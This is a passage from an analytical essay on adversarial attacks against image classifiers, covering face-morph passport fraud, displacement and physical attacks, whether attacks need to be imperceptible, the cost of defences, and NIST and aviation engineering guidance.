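A subtler case is passport fraud using a morph, a blend of two portraits that resembles both people closely enough for them to share a passport. Morphing programs usually warp the two faces until their features line up and then average them. According to Busch (2023), German activists obtained a genuine passport in 2018 using a photo that blended one member's face with that of the politician Federica Mogherini. He also cites a Slovenian police report of more than 40 cases at Ljubljana airport within 12 months.

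The total number of morphs is uncertain. Science Norway reports that European border inspectors have found more than 1,000. But Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* describes a survey of 20 agencies in which about half had never found a morph and the others had found one to five each, or about 50 in total at most. The Slovenian cases alone nearly match that total, so the survey must have missed many. Neither count includes undetected morphs.

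Face morphs show that attackers make geometric edits to get past both software and people. But a morph also blends in a second person's face, so it is not a small adversarial displacement field. It has to look like a plausible portrait but doesn't have to be indistinguishable from an original.

Alaifari, Xiao and their colleagues ran their displacement attacks on networks they controlled, so their results don't show whether anyone has used such an attack against a deployed system. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that it has not happened, because the operator sees only a normal-looking file and a wrong label. A classifier that is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary images makes 50,000 errors per million images, and a few deliberate ones would be hard to pick out without the original files.

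### Attackers who alter an object

Moving parts of a real object by a fraction of a pixel is harder. Suppose a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills 50 pixels of a car's camera image. Each pixel covers 1.5 centimetres, so shifting the edges of the letters by half a pixel means moving them 7.5 millimetres on the sign. When the car has halved its distance, the same change is a full pixel. The pixel grid also falls differently on the sign in every frame, so a deformation field tuned to one alignment may fail at the next. The attacker therefore needs a pattern that works across many sizes and positions, which will usually require larger changes.

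Su and colleagues list physical attacks on infrared cameras, which use heat-patterned patches or hot or cold blocks worn on the body. These attacks change brightness in the image but leave the outlines of objects in place.

### Whether an attack needs to be invisible

Attackers may have little reason to make the imperceptible changes that these defences guard against. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works in any light. If a driver alters a number plate so subtly that only the software misreads it, the misreading may trigger a human review. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs stops both the software and the reviewer from reading it.

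An attacker may not need to change the image. Every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary pictures, so an attacker can submit them until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences lower accuracy on such pictures, which makes this easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested an MNIST network that nobody had broken within its pixel-noise limit. Changes to unimportant background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit also caused errors, typically within six tries.

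One reply is that robustness to imperceptible changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make visible changes can also make imperceptible ones, so a classifier that fails on imperceptible changes cannot be secure against that attacker. This justifies testing for imperceptible changes, but the MNIST example shows that passing such a test guarantees little.

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks give a rough idea. Compared with training on ℓ2 noise alone, their combination of a penalty and training on stAdv cost 3.93 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and gained 59.42 points under stAdv. If q is the share of images that an attacker has deformed, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

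59.42q > 3.93(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 6 per cent. Few services are likely to face that many attacks, although one successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. In a dissenting passage of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, their co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that errors matter more to security when attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models.

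Human inspection gives attackers another reason to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable change can keep an attack going for longer and make it easier to deny. But in tests reported in the University of Reading's *Man vs Machine*, border guards who compared a passport photo with a trusted live picture correctly judged whether the photo was a morph, or blended face, only 64.7 per cent of the time. Face comparison experts were right 72.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If inspectors are wrong this often about blended faces, an attacker has little need for a change that nobody could see.

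The best-supported reply is that images can change by accident, regardless of which methods criminals prefer. The one-pixel and video experiments found errors under movements that ordinary cameras make. These results support making systems stable under common movements such as small translations and rotations. They give less support to defending against the worst possible displacement field, which a camera is very unlikely to produce by chance.

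### Official guidance and engineering requirements

In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance on detecting morphs in places such as passport offices and border crossings (NIST, 2025). It covers detection software, face recognition, trained staff, and what an agency might do after software or a person flags a photo. The guidance is procedural and does not specify how large a displacement a face recognition network must tolerate. Taking photos on site can also remove the opportunity to edit the file. Germany, for instance, lets applicants have their passport photos taken inside municipal offices.

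Aviation engineers describe the requirements in terms of regular movements. Cohen and colleagues write that image functions in safety-critical systems often have to be insensitive to small rotations, scaling, shearing and translations. Durand and colleagues say that regulated industries need formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions, including camera motion. These are the engineers' own accounts of what approval involves, and the movements they list match the accidental changes with the strongest evidence. A manufacturer can state how far a camera may tilt or vibrate, but would find it much harder to say which free displacement fields an aircraft should expect, except perhaps in turbulent air.
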